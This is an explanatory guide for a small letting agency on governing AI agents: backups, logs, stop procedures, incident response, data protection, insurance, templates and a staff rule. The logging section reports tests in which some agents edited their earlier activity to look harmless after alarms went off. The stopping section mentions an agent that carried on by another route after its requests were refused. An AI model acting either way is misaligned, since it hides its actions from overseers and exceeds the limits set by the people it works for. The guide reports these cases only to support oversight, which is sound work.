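An independent backup is a copy in a separate service with its own login, which neither the agent nor the staff's everyday accounts can delete. PocketOS's founder saw the need for one when the company's ordinary backups seemed to vanish along with its database. The backup needs as much protection as the original. ICAEW reports that the intruder in the August theft from Beacon, the charity database supplier, probably copied customers' data from the backups.

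How long the backup keeps old copies matters as well. If it keeps them for 30 days, and nobody notices for six weeks that the agent entered a wrong phone number in the contractor list, every copy will contain the mistake. Keeping one copy a month for a year would preserve the correct number, and this costs little for lists and spreadsheets. Keeping copies of tenants' documents for longer also leaves more data for a thief to find.

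Every three months, the office manager can test the backups by restoring a folder to a new location and opening several files, which takes about twenty minutes. The test may reveal an expired login or a folder that nobody included in the backup. The manager also needs to ask the tenancy software's supplier whether it can restore one customer's records from a particular day, because it may back up the whole system but be unable to do this.

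Agents themselves offer little help with recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information between tasks, found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of 435 works. Commercial products may do better, but an owner shouldn't assume so.

### Logs that someone can read

The NCSC published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, which formal guidance will replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* says the advice is aimed mainly at organisations that build environments for highly autonomous agents. ICAEW says it is also meant for small organisations. Dedicated hardware and filtered networks are impractical for most ten-person offices, but the advice on logs, responsibility and stopping an agent still applies to them.

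The NCSC wants organisations to be able to examine what an agent did, both soon afterwards and much later. That includes the agent's own transcript and the records of the systems around it, if possible in a form that nobody can alter. The agent's transcript isn't enough because, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute described by ICAEW, some agents edited their earlier activity to make it look harmless after alarms went off. The institute had switched off safeguards that public products have, so this is not how an office agent normally behaves.

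For the letting agency, the useful records are the sent folder, the file service's activity list and the sign-in log on the mail administration page. Somebody has to review them, and the office manager could spend ten minutes each Friday checking that five of the week's actions match real repairs. The manager should also find out how long the firm's subscription keeps the logs, since if they are deleted after a month, the firm can't use them to trace older mistakes.

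Tenants will notice some errors before the staff do. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that customers should be able to challenge an agent's action without access to an employee's agent software. Putting a phone number in the agent's email signature is a free way to let them do this.

The NCSC also suggests running agents only during office hours at first, when people are around to watch, and extending to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. A small office could keep to office hours for the first month.

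### Stopping an agent

The NCSC advises that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent at once. Turner notes that this may take more than stopping the AI program, and that the NCSC also wants organisations to have a quick way to cut the agent's network access and its link to the model.

Closing a browser tab does not stop an agent that runs on its maker's servers, and refusing its requests may not stop it either. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC counts keys, connected-app permissions and signed-in sessions as part of the damage an agent can do, so stopping an agent also means revoking those.

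The office manager can write the procedure on one page:

1. Suspend the agent account. If the agent uses an employee's account, sign that account out everywhere.
2. Revoke the agent's access tokens in every service it connects to.
3. Pause or cancel its scheduled tasks on its maker's website.
4. Delete its keys and change any password it was given.
5. If it runs on a laptop, disconnect the laptop from the network but leave it switched on.

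Two people should know how to stop the agent and have the administrator login, in case one is away. They can rehearse it on a quiet afternoon and time it. Afterwards they should check that the agent's access has ended, as they would when a member of staff leaves. The rehearsal will also show what a sudden stop leaves half done, such as a plumber's visit that the tenant hasn't been told about.

### The first hour

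DSIT found that only 21% of micro businesses had a formal incident response plan. ICAEW advises organisations to write and test one that includes how they will contact technology suppliers and customers. A ten-person firm's plan needs little more than the stop procedure, a list of phone numbers and the order of steps. It should be on paper in case nobody can access email.

Suppose a tenant calls the letting agency at 9.40 about an email telling them to let an engineer in at noon, but nobody at the agency has booked one.

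1. From 9.40 to 9.45, the office manager suspends the agent account and writes down the time. The owner checks for unexpected payments and, if there are any, calls the bank immediately on a number from its website or a bank card.
2. From 9.45 to 9.55, the office manager completes the stop procedure from a computer the agent has never used. The owner calls the IT provider.
3. From 9.55 to 10.10, the property manager opens the sent folder and finds that 11 tenants received the message. Staff divide the list and call them, starting with anyone who expects a visitor soonest. They don't use email, because an intruder may still be reading it.
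4. From 10.10 to 10.25, the office manager saves the agent's history, the sent messages, the sign-in log and the email that seems to have started it all. Nobody deletes anything or asks the agent to tidy up.
5. From 10.25 to 10.35, staff list what else changed since the agent last did something they know was right. They look for deleted messages, new mail-forwarding rules, altered files and changed contractor details.
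6. From 10.35 to 10.40, the owner decides who will handle repairs by hand that day and who will speak to landlords. The owner also checks which deadlines apply for telling regulators and the insurer.

The times are only a guide, and the order depends on what has happened. If the agent had deleted files but sent nothing, saving the evidence would come before any calls, and restoring the files could wait until the IT provider had confirmed that nobody else was in the account. The agent stays off until somebody can explain what caused the message. If the cause was a hostile email, deleting it isn't enough, because another can arrive at the same address.

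## What do the law, insurers and customers require?

An organisation is responsible for what its AI agent does even if it has no AI policy, and usually even if the owner didn't know about the agent. Most of the relevant law is older than agents and rarely mentions them. It also varies by country. In this section the letting agency is in England, and the text covers EU and US differences where they matter.

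### Personal data that an agent handles

The UK kept the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) after Brexit and has changed it only modestly, so the main duties are the same in the UK and the EU. These duties apply to firms of any size. An organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is a "controller", and a supplier that handles the data on its behalf is a "processor". The letting agency is the controller of its tenants' records, and the company that runs the repairs agent would normally be its processor.

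The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, states in its January 2026 report on agents that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of any agent they develop, deploy or build into their systems. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that an agent has no legal personality, so it cannot take over any of that responsibility. The ICO's Richard Nevinson said in October that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026).

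The January report gives three examples of poorly implemented systems: those with no clear purpose, those connected to databases they don't need, and those that nobody can secure, monitor or stop. A repairs agent in the property manager's own mailbox matches the second example. Giving the agent a separate mailbox also helps the agency comply with the GDPR, which limits personal data to what the purpose requires. The manager's old mail includes a tenant's account of an illness, and health information has extra legal protection.

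The ICO has not yet issued binding rules on agents, and it describes the January report as early-stage thinking, not guidance. On 8 October it published a 37-page call for evidence that gives its current reading of the law and will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026). *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the call contains 30 requests for evidence, including on logs that record which agent took each action and on summaries of what an agent did and with whose data. These requests impose no duties, but they suggest what the code may cover. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

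### The contract with the vendor

Article 28 of the GDPR requires a written contract between a controller and each processor. The contract must describe the data and the purpose, and bind the vendor to:

- use the data only on the organisation's documented instructions
- keep it secure and confidential
- get permission before passing it to another processor
- help with breaches and with people's requests to see their data
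- delete or return the data at the end.

Business AI plans usually include these terms in a standard "data processing agreement", which the owner can accept online. If the vendor holds data in another country, the agreement should also cover the transfer. Consumer plans generally lack such an agreement because the vendor's customer is the individual, not the employer. So if the property manager connects a personal subscription to the repairs mailbox, the letting agency is probably breaking the law as soon as the AI agent reads a tenant's email, even if no data leaks.

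The agency also has to tell tenants what kinds of companies receive their data. If its privacy notice already explains why it uses the data, a sentence about suppliers of AI software may be enough.

### Seventy-two hours to report a breach

Under the GDPR, a personal data breach includes accidental loss or alteration of the data, as well as theft and disclosure to the wrong person. An agent that emails one tenant's bank details to another tenant has caused a breach, even though no attacker was involved.

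The controller must report a breach to the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk to people is high, the controller must also tell them without undue delay. It must keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't report.

Weekends count towards the reporting deadline. If the letting agency establishes at 9.40 on a Friday that an intruder used its AI agent to copy tenants' details, the deadline is 9.40 on Monday. The first report can be incomplete, so the owner shouldn't wait for the IT provider to find the cause.

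A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. But if a vendor knows only the employee, as Context.ai did at Vercel, it may never contact the firm.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the EU deadline to 96 hours and limiting reports to high-risk breaches. This proposal is separate from the AI Act changes described below and doesn't affect the UK deadline. EU firms can check their national regulator's website for the current rule.

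### What the EU AI Act asks of a firm that only uses AI

The AI Act puts most of its duties on "providers", the companies that develop AI systems and sell them or put them into service under their own name. An organisation of any size that uses an AI system for its work is a "deployer". 9am.works, a site for freelancers, points out that this includes even a freelancer who drafts a client proposal with AI.

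AI literacy is the duty most small deployers will notice. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, softened it. Deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff", but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. According to the regulation's preamble, the stricter version had burdened smaller firms in particular.

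A ten-person firm can probably meet the AI literacy duty with a short session on what the approved agent can access and a dated note of who attended. Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* quotes the European Commission's advice that organisations need no certificate and can keep an internal record of training. That advice is a reason to be suspicious of anyone selling an AI certificate as compulsory. The Commission first published its questions and answers on the duty in May 2025, according to the National Law Review, when the wording was stricter.

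The same regulation postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the rules for uses listed in the Act's Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment among these uses, and the annex includes systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. For AI built into regulated products, such as some medical devices, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028.

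From December 2027, a firm that uses a high-risk system to sort CVs will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is being used. Annex III also covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness. An EU letting agency that uses AI to rank prospective tenants by their ability to pay could therefore be covered, but one that only uses an agent to book plumbers would not be.

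Other laws still cover these uses during the delay. Data protection and discrimination law, for example, already apply to an agent that rejects applicants. EU law tightly restricts significant decisions made without human involvement, while the UK now permits more of them, provided people can contest the decision and ask for human review.

Some transparency duties also began on 2 August 2026, as Abreu Advogados notes. For example, deployers must disclose deepfakes, and providers must design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. A firm that builds its own agent to write to customers may count as a provider, so it should state in the agent's signature that the writer is an AI.

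The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. The Act probably doesn't cover the letting agency, but it can apply to firms outside the EU whose AI output people use in the EU. A monthly report that an AI agent writes for a landlord in Spain might count as such output.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as a firm promising to keep customers' data private and then giving it to an unapproved agent. Many states have broad privacy laws, but these often exempt small firms by setting minimums for revenue or the number of people whose data they hold.

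An organisation's legal requirements often depend more on its sector than on its state. A dental practice covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, needs a "business associate agreement" with an agent's vendor before the agent handles patient records for the practice. Tax preparers and mortgage brokers have to follow the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule on customer data, with some exemptions for small firms.

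| | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | UK GDPR, for firms of any size | GDPR, for firms of any size | Depends on the state and sector |
| Reporting a breach | 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours, with a longer deadline proposed | Every state has a law, and the deadlines differ |
| AI training for staff | No AI-specific duty | Measures to support AI literacy | No general duty |
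| AI in recruitment | Data protection and equality law | The same kinds of law, plus high-risk rules from December 2027 | The main federal discrimination laws start at 15 or 20 employees; some states and cities go further |

A letting agency in Ohio would therefore start with its state's breach law, while one in England starts with the ICO.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in February 2024. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

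Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information the chatbot gave. The tribunal said this treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

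This was a small claim about a chatbot, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow it. But the reasoning also fits an AI agent that sends email. A tenant who receives a promise from the letting agency's email address can't tell whether a person or an AI agent wrote it, or whether the owner approved the AI agent. A letting agency also acts for its landlords, so a promise to a tenant might bind the landlord, who could then claim against the agency.

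Unwanted purchases raise a different question, because the seller has usually done nothing wrong. In most US states, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed the deal. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and the platform, Quoine, had cancelled the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that Quoine had no right to do so. Because the programs only followed fixed instructions, the court assessed the alleged mistake by what the programmer knew. An agent based on a language model does not just follow fixed instructions, so another court might reason differently.

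The safest assumption is that a firm will have to pay for what its agent orders, unless the seller knew or should have known about the mistake. UK and EU consumers can cancel many online purchases within 14 days, but businesses don't have that right. If the repairs agent orders £900 of boiler work when the landlord has authorised only £250, the engineer who did the work in good faith will expect the full amount. The landlord may refuse to pay more than £250, leaving the agency to cover the remaining £650.

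The agency is unlikely to recover much from the agent's maker. Software terms often cap the maker's liability at roughly what the customer paid over the past year, which is $240 for a $20 monthly subscription.

### What cyber insurers ask

Not all insurers ask applicants about AI. The American insurer At-Bay does not mention it in the 31 numbered questions of its *Cyber Insurance Application* (2026), dated June, or in the 17 questions of its *Cyber Short Insurance Application* (2026). On both forms, At-Bay asks whether the firm enforces multi-factor authentication on all email access and keeps backups offline or with a cloud provider. On the longer form, it also asks whether at least two employees authorise and verify transfers over $25,000.

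This is only one insurer. Sellers reports in *Your client's staff are pasting data into ChatGPT* that UK insurers have no standard question about AI use but are starting to ask about it. A firm may be asked about AI use at its next renewal, even if the last form didn't mention it, and an agent register would help the owner answer.

Using agents can make a firm's answers to the older questions false. If the letting agency ticks "yes" for multi-factor authentication but staff and an agent share the repairs mailbox with only a password, the answer is false. An agent that prepares a payment doesn't count as one of the two employees who must check it. At-Bay's form warns that a misrepresentation or omission can be grounds for cancelling the policy from its start date. At-Bay's *Cyber Renewal Insurance Application* (2025) also asks whether the firm's earlier answers on security controls have changed.

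UK businesses buying insurance also have a duty under the Insurance Act 2015 to present the risk fairly, which can include disclosing material facts the insurer hasn't asked about. The letting agency should tell the insurer in writing about an AI agent that reads tenants' mail or prepares payments, and keep the reply.

### Exclusions in other policies

The clearest AI exclusions are in American general liability policies, which cover claims for harm such as injuries and damaged property. Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard wording for insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI. The last category includes libel and some invasions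 of privacy.

The AI exclusions apply only if an insurer adds them to a policy. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen more insurers file to use them, but it gives no count of the policies affected. If a US letting agency's policy contained such an exclusion, the agency might have no general liability cover if its AI agent closed a report of a gas leak and a tenant was hurt, or if the AI agent wrongly accused a contractor of theft in an email.

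A wrong statement that only costs a customer money, as in *Moffatt*, is more likely to fall under professional indemnity insurance, which covers mistakes in a firm's services. Stolen data usually falls under cyber insurance. The insurer Chubb tells brokers that AI losses will appear as cyber breaches, fraud or negligence claims rather than as a separate category. In a companion leaflet, it warns that gaps or unclear wording could leave a firm without the cover it expects, which it calls "silent AI risk". The ambiguity is real, although Chubb benefits from this worry because it sells insurance.

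IT Brew (2025) reports that the cyber insurer Coalition had no separate AI policy in December 2025. Its head of cyber underwriting thought the useful question was whether existing insurance covers the risks AI creates. A small firm such as the letting agency could ask its broker which of its policies would pay if an agent emailed 300 tenants' details to a stranger, made a false promise to a landlord, or put a thief's account number on an invoice that the owner then paid. The diverted payment may be the hardest to insure, because some policies cover such payments only if staff first phoned to check the new account details.

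### When a client's rules are stricter than the law

Using a connector can comply with data protection law and still breach a professional duty. Solicitors in England and Wales must keep the affairs of current and former clients confidential unless the law or the client permits disclosure. The American Bar Association advised in July 2024 that lawyers need a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into an AI tool that learns from what users type. A general line in the engagement letter isn't enough. A vendor's promise not to train on the data addresses the concern about the tool learning from it, but the firm still has to check who at the vendor can read the data.

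Consent is harder to manage when a connector gives an agent access to the office mailbox, because the agent can also reach the messages of clients who refused consent. Accountants, therapists and medical practices have the same problem, though their duties depend on the profession and country.

A small firm may also be a processor for its own customers. A bookkeeper who runs payroll for twenty shops, for example, handles employee data on the shops' behalf. Under Article 28, the bookkeeper can't bring in another processor, including an agent's vendor, without the shops' written authorisation. Some contracts give general permission, as long as the bookkeeper tells the shops about each new supplier and gives them time to object.

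Other contracts restrict who may see information, whether or not it is personal data. A confidentiality clause might limit access to "employees and professional advisers", which would exclude an AI vendor. The owner can find most of these terms by searching client contracts for "confidential", "subcontractor", "processor" and "third party".

Suppose a property company owns 40 of the 300 homes that the letting agency manages, and its contract with the agency forbids sharing tenants' details with suppliers it hasn't approved. The agency's owner can ask the company to approve the AI agent's vendor. Until it agrees, the office manager should leave those 40 homes out of the AI agent's sheet and give their tenants a different repairs address, where a person reads the messages.

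## Which templates exist, and what should a ten-person organisation take from them?

Public bodies and non-profits publish free guides to using AI safely, and some offer policies that an organisation can edit and adopt. The letting agency could take useful wording on data, vendors and oversight from one of these policies. But none of the general guides covers staff who leave, and those with the most detail on agents require work that a small office can't do, so the agency still has to write about two pages of its own.

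### The guides and templates

The closest match is the Cyber Readiness Institute's guide, which is entirely about agents and is written for firms with little or no technical expertise. It has ten steps for reducing risk and a list of questions to ask vendors.

The Australian Signals Directorate worked with New Zealand's cyber security centre and a council of Australian small business organisations to write a shorter guide for small businesses. It came out on 14 January, according to NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence guide for small businesses* (2026). The guide covers cloud services such as ChatGPT and Copilot, and includes a checklist of nine statements for the owner to tick.

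The longest template is the guidance on agents from ASD's ACSC and its five partner agencies. Its Appendix A is a one-page list of 18 things to have in place before introducing an agent.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says most AI guidance assumes abundant resources. It gives smaller organisations five first steps: assess whether they are ready, set guidelines for personal use of AI, choose a suitable task, limit what the system can do, and decide which protections matter most. It adds that not being ready is no failure, since early research suggests that small businesses can gain by letting others adopt AI first.

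The Australian government's National AI Centre has published two editable documents. The *AI policy guide and template* (2026) is a complete policy with blanks for the organisation's name, and the *AI register template* (2026) is a table for listing AI systems.

Charities have more choice. Infoxchange's *DIY AI use policy* (2026) is an editable policy for non-profits that comes with an AI asset register. The Digital Transformation Hub's *Ethical AI policy NFP template* includes sensible advice to use simple sentences and plain English. In the UK, Charity Excellence offers a free policy template in Word and a longer governance framework (2026) that helps trustees decide which ethical principles apply to their charity.

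| Document | Published | Form and length | Written for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Readiness Institute, agent guide | March 2026 | 13 pages | Small and medium-sized firms |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, small business guide | January 2026 | About 1,900 words, including a nine-item checklist | Small business owners and staff |
| ASD's ACSC and partners, agent guidance | May 2026 | 28 pages, including the one-page Appendix A | Government, critical infrastructure and industry |
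| CSET, first steps | Undated | About 2,200 words | Small and medium-sized organisations with few resources |
| National AI Centre, policy template | May 2026 | About 1,500 words, editable | Any organisation that uses AI |
| National AI Centre, register template | June 2026 | 12 fields, editable | Any organisation that uses AI |
| Infoxchange, policy template | May 2026 | Editable policy, with a separate register | Non-profits |

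More may be coming. The National AI Centre's *When AI agents interact* promises new guidance on agents, and formal UK guidance is still due to replace the NCSC's August advice. On 10 November, Dynamic Business' *Six operational guardrails every business needs before handing tasks to AI agents* was still drawing its advice for small firms from several general documents.

### Trying them on the repairs agent

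The next table compares the general guides and templates on six things the letting agency needs to settle. "Partly" means the document raises the subject but gives a small office too little to act on.

| Document | Agent accounts | Connector scope | Approval of actions | Staff leaving | Stopping an agent | Restoring data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Readiness Institute | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No, only deleting its memory | No |
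| Australian Signals Directorate, small business guide | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| ASD's ACSC and partners | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| CSET | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| National AI Centre, policy | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| National AI Centre, register | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The owner of the letting agency could complete all nine items on the Australian Signals Directorate's checklist and still have an agent, connected to the old mailbox by the property manager, that can read 180,000 messages and write to anyone. The checklist covers understanding the benefits and risks of AI, knowing what information is safe to share, and checking what data the tool collects, who owns it and whether the vendor trains models on it. It also covers knowing how to check the agent's answers, training staff, looking at the vendor's security and knowing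 what to do after an incident.

Most people will read the checklist item about sharing as a question about what they type or upload, though a careful owner might notice that connecting a mailbox shares everything in it. The guide recommends controlling access by role and keeping a person involved in high-stakes decisions, but the checklist includes neither. For a firm that only uses chatbots, the checklist is good and takes about ten minutes to read.

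The Cyber Readiness Institute's steps would have caught most of this. They include a separate identity for the agent, access to only what the task needs, human approval before the agent emails a customer, and an inventory of the systems and data each agent can reach. But nothing in the guide would prompt the office manager to look for an agent connected to a shared mailbox when the property manager resigns in October. The institute also tells firms to add agents to their incident plan but doesn't explain how to switch one off.

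The National AI Centre's policy requires that people be able to pause, override or shut down an AI system, and that critical services keep a manual alternative. A ten-person organisation should copy both requirements. But it is too small for the policy's six roles, which include a compliance monitor and a governance committee, or for a risk and impact assessment, rigorous testing and continuous monitoring of every system.

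The register from the National AI Centre has no field for what a system can open or do, so an agent that drafts replies and one that can empty the mailbox could have identical entries. Several descriptions in the June version are also in the wrong row. For instance, the description beside "Registered date" is for a risk assessment result. The examples in the last column are right, so anyone using the template should follow those. Organisations are also meant to list AI features inside ordinary software, which would remind an owner to ask what else the firm's chatbot subscription can now do. However, staff add a system only after somebody has approved it, so unapproved agents won't appear.

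Of the 18 items in the Appendix A that ASD's ACSC and its partners wrote, about four suit a ten-person office:

- give the agent the minimum access for its role
- limit that access to the exact files, actions and period it needs
- use only components whose effects the owner understands
- plan for incidents and test the plan.

The time limit is the most useful of these, because none of the other documents suggests giving an agent's access an end date. The main text also usefully suggests regularly comparing the list of authorised agents with the agents that are actually running. Most of the remaining items, such as checking the integrity of messages between components, are jobs for the people who build agents. An owner could ask a vendor about them but would have trouble judging the answers.

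One charity policy, the *Artificial Intelligence Policy* from the Canadian law firm Charity Law Group, expressly covers agents, meaning tools that act on their own across systems. It also covers tools that staff use through their own accounts or devices. Both provisions are worth adding to any template clearly written for chatbots. A charity can check its preferred template by searching for "agent", "connect", "approve", "leave", "stop" and "restore". If a word is missing, the charity will probably have to write the section on that topic itself.

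### Could the IT provider do the monitoring?

The Cyber Readiness Institute advises firms to define normal behaviour for each agent, such as how much data it opens, and to monitor in real time for departures from it. At five alerts a day, this would take the letting agency about 200 hours a year. The IT provider could do the monitoring instead, and CSET recommends using outside services to fill gaps in a small organisation's skills.

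Neither publisher gives a price, so the agency would need a quote. Suppose the provider charges £60 an hour and checking every alert costs about £12,000 a year. If the provider's software could safely dismiss nine alerts in ten, the cost would fall to about £1,200, plus the price of the software. An agent that saves an hour a day of somebody's time, at £20 an hour, is worth £5,000 a year. Full monitoring would cost more than the agent saves, but a well-filtered service might be affordable. These rates are invented, but an owner can repeat the calculation with a real quote.

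Even a good provider can't tell whether an agent has booked the right plumber. It would see an email sent at an odd hour or an unusual number of files being opened, but it wouldn't know that the tenant in Flat 3 has already had the boiler fixed, which the property manager would notice at once.

A simpler version of the same idea is to count the agent's emails once a week. The repairs agent sends about eight a day, or about 40 in a normal week. When the office manager checks a few of the week's actions on Friday, they can also count the messages in the sent folder. If there are 200, they stop the agent and find out why. The count takes a minute, but a problem may go unnoticed for several days. Some vendors monitor for unusual behaviour, and the Cyber Readiness Institute suggests asking about this before choosing one.

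The provider is better value for setup. The account settings and the backup take the office manager about eight hours in the first month, which would cost £480 at the same rate. A provider that does this work every week will also make fewer mistakes. The agency could also reasonably pay it to remove leavers' access and to suspend the agent when both people with the administrator login are away.

An IT provider usually holds the most powerful login in the firm, so its own security matters too. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) tells organisations that depend on outside providers to make sure those providers apply strong security measures. Before the next renewal, the owner can ask:

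- Does our contract cover AI agents, including ones that staff connect themselves?
- Who can suspend an account for us in the evening, and how quickly?
- Which of your staff can log in as our administrator, and do they all need a second proof?
- Do you run any AI agents in our accounts?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the provider's agent belongs on the agency's register. In a firm without a provider, none of this gets done unless the office manager does it.

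### Do owners act on guidance?

A template helps only if the organisation uses it. The best evidence on what small firms do with security advice is the NCSC's *Motivating small organisations to take action*, which evaluates a free service called the Cyber Action Toolkit. The NCSC wanted something small organisations would act on, because it had seen people from them skim its web pages and wrongly assume they had already done what the pages advised.

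The toolkit divides security advice into small steps. Users mark each one as done and get rewards for their progress. The NCSC tested an early version by giving each of 67 microbusinesses one of three versions of its basic advice and two weeks to do as much of it as they liked. The advice had about 17 steps, on subjects such as email accounts and password managers.

| What the firm received | Average number of steps completed |
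|---|---|
| The existing Small Business Guide | 1.38 |
| An article with the advice divided into steps | 1.48 |
| The toolkit, with steps, progress marking and rewards | 4.00 |

Dividing the advice into steps made almost no difference by itself. The improvement came with the toolkit, and the people who used it said that marking things as complete kept them going. They still left more than three-quarters of the steps undone, although they were paid to take part. The firms also reported their own progress, and each group had only about 22 firms, so a few keen owners could have noticeably changed a group's average.

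The NCSC then opened a longer version to unpaid users for five months, and about 2,500 people visited. Excluding visitors who completed no steps, the average was 7.9 steps out of about 30. The NCSC presents this as an improvement on the earlier version's 4.0, but the list was nearly twice as long, so the share of steps completed rose only from 23.5% to 25.9%. About a fifth of the users came through a network of cyber resilience centres, and the NCSC acknowledges that these people were probably already interested in security.

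People seem to carry out most of the steps they attempt correctly. In a separate check, six microbusinesses marked 133 steps as done or already done, and a security adviser judged that they had done 93% of them correctly. That is encouraging for an office manager who worries about breaking something, although six firms is a very small sample.

The NCSC's tests did not measure whether the firms had fewer break-ins. The NCSC assumed that each correctly completed step makes a firm safer, which is reasonable for steps such as securing email. The versions it tested covered ordinary security, so owners might be more or less willing to act on advice about agents. The public version has been available since October 2025, and the letting agency could use it for the basics.

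The agency's own plan should be a list that somebody ticks off, with the most valuable jobs at the top. If the agency is typical, it will finish about a quarter of the list.

### Who is in charge?

Somebody has to own the list. The NCSC's May advice was to settle who owns an agent before deploying it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. CSET expects that in a small organisation this will be an existing leader with several other jobs. The National AI Centre's six roles fit three people at the letting agency, plus everyone else:

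| Person | Responsible for |
|---|---|
| Owner | Approving the staff rule and each agent; payments; dealing with clients, the insurer and regulators |
| Office manager | The register, account settings, checks and leavers |
| Property manager | The repairs agent's daily work, including every email it writes |
| Everyone | Following the rule and reporting problems |

The business owner is the named owner of the whole arrangement. The register lists a "person responsible" for each agent, because "owner" could be mistaken for the business owner. The property manager is the right choice for the repairs agent because they are most likely to notice a wrong booking. They don't hold the administrator login, so they can't widen the agent's access when a task fails.

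This leaves nobody senior to check the owner, so the office manager should include the owner's accounts in every check. The owner should say so in front of the staff.

### A one-page rule for staff

The letting agency's rule is below in full. It fits on one side of paper and assumes the firm has bought a business AI account.

> **Using AI agents at work**
>
> *From 18 January 2027. Ask the office manager if you are unsure, or the owner if the office manager is away.*
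>
> An AI agent is software that does things for you, such as sending an email or booking a visit. These rules cover every agent you use for our work, including free ones and ones on your own phone. They apply to the owner too.
>
> 1. Use the firm's AI account for work. You can ask it questions and have it draft text without permission, but leave out identity documents, bank details and anything about a person's health.
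> 2. Ask the office manager before you connect an agent to email, a calendar, files or any other work system. You will get an answer within two working days.
> 3. Never give an agent your password or let it use a browser where you are signed in to work systems or the bank.
> 4. Keep agents out of the accounts, the tenancy software and the identity documents.
> 5. Before an email written by an agent goes to anyone outside the firm, read it and check the recipient and attachments.
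> 6. Only the owner releases payments. If someone's bank details change, phone them on the number we already had.
> 7. Keep the 40 homes on the office manager's list out of all AI tools until we tell you the client has agreed.
> 8. If an agent does something odd, tell the office manager at once, in person or by phone. Don't delete anything or ask the agent to fix it.
> 9. Before you leave the firm, go through your agents and connected apps with the office manager.
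> 10. If you already use an agent we don't know about, tell us by 29 January. You won't be in trouble, and we will help you find another way to do the job.

Rule 2 commits the office manager to a two-day deadline, which the firm should lengthen if it isn't realistic. Rule 7 comes from one client's contract. Another firm might have no such restriction, and a therapy practice might have to keep all client records out.

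A charity would need to change a few lines. The opening should mention volunteers and trustees, who often work from their own accounts. Rule 4 should name the donor database and the records of the people the charity helps. The treasurer might replace the owner in rule 6. If the only office worker is a part-time administrator, a trustee should be the second contact.

### One row of the register

The letting agency's register is a spreadsheet with a row for each agent. The row for the repairs agent is shown here as a column so that it fits on the page. The register keeps seven of the National AI Centre's twelve fields, in plainer words, and adds six.

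| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Repairs agent |
| Product and supplier | The firm's business AI plan; the owner accepted the data agreement on 12 January 2027 |
| Status | Trial, weekdays from 9 to 5 |
| Person responsible | Property manager; office manager when they are away |
| Purpose | Arrange contractors' visits for repair requests |
| Account (added) | "repairs-agent", with its own mailbox and no administrator rights |
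| Can read (added) | Repair messages from the last 90 days; a sheet of 260 homes; the contractor list; its instructions |
| Can do alone (added) | Save drafts; add appointments to the repairs calendar, without sending invitations |
| Needs approval (added) | Every email, from the property manager; every invoice, from the owner |
| Must not | Change contractors' details; agree to work above the landlord's limit; deal with gas leaks or other emergencies |
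| How to stop it (added) | Suspend the account, then follow the printed stop procedure in the office manager's top drawer |
| Date added | 25 January 2027 |
| Access ends (added) | 30 April 2027, unless the owner renews it |

The sheet leaves out that client's 40 homes. If the client agrees, the office manager adds them and changes the entry on the same day.

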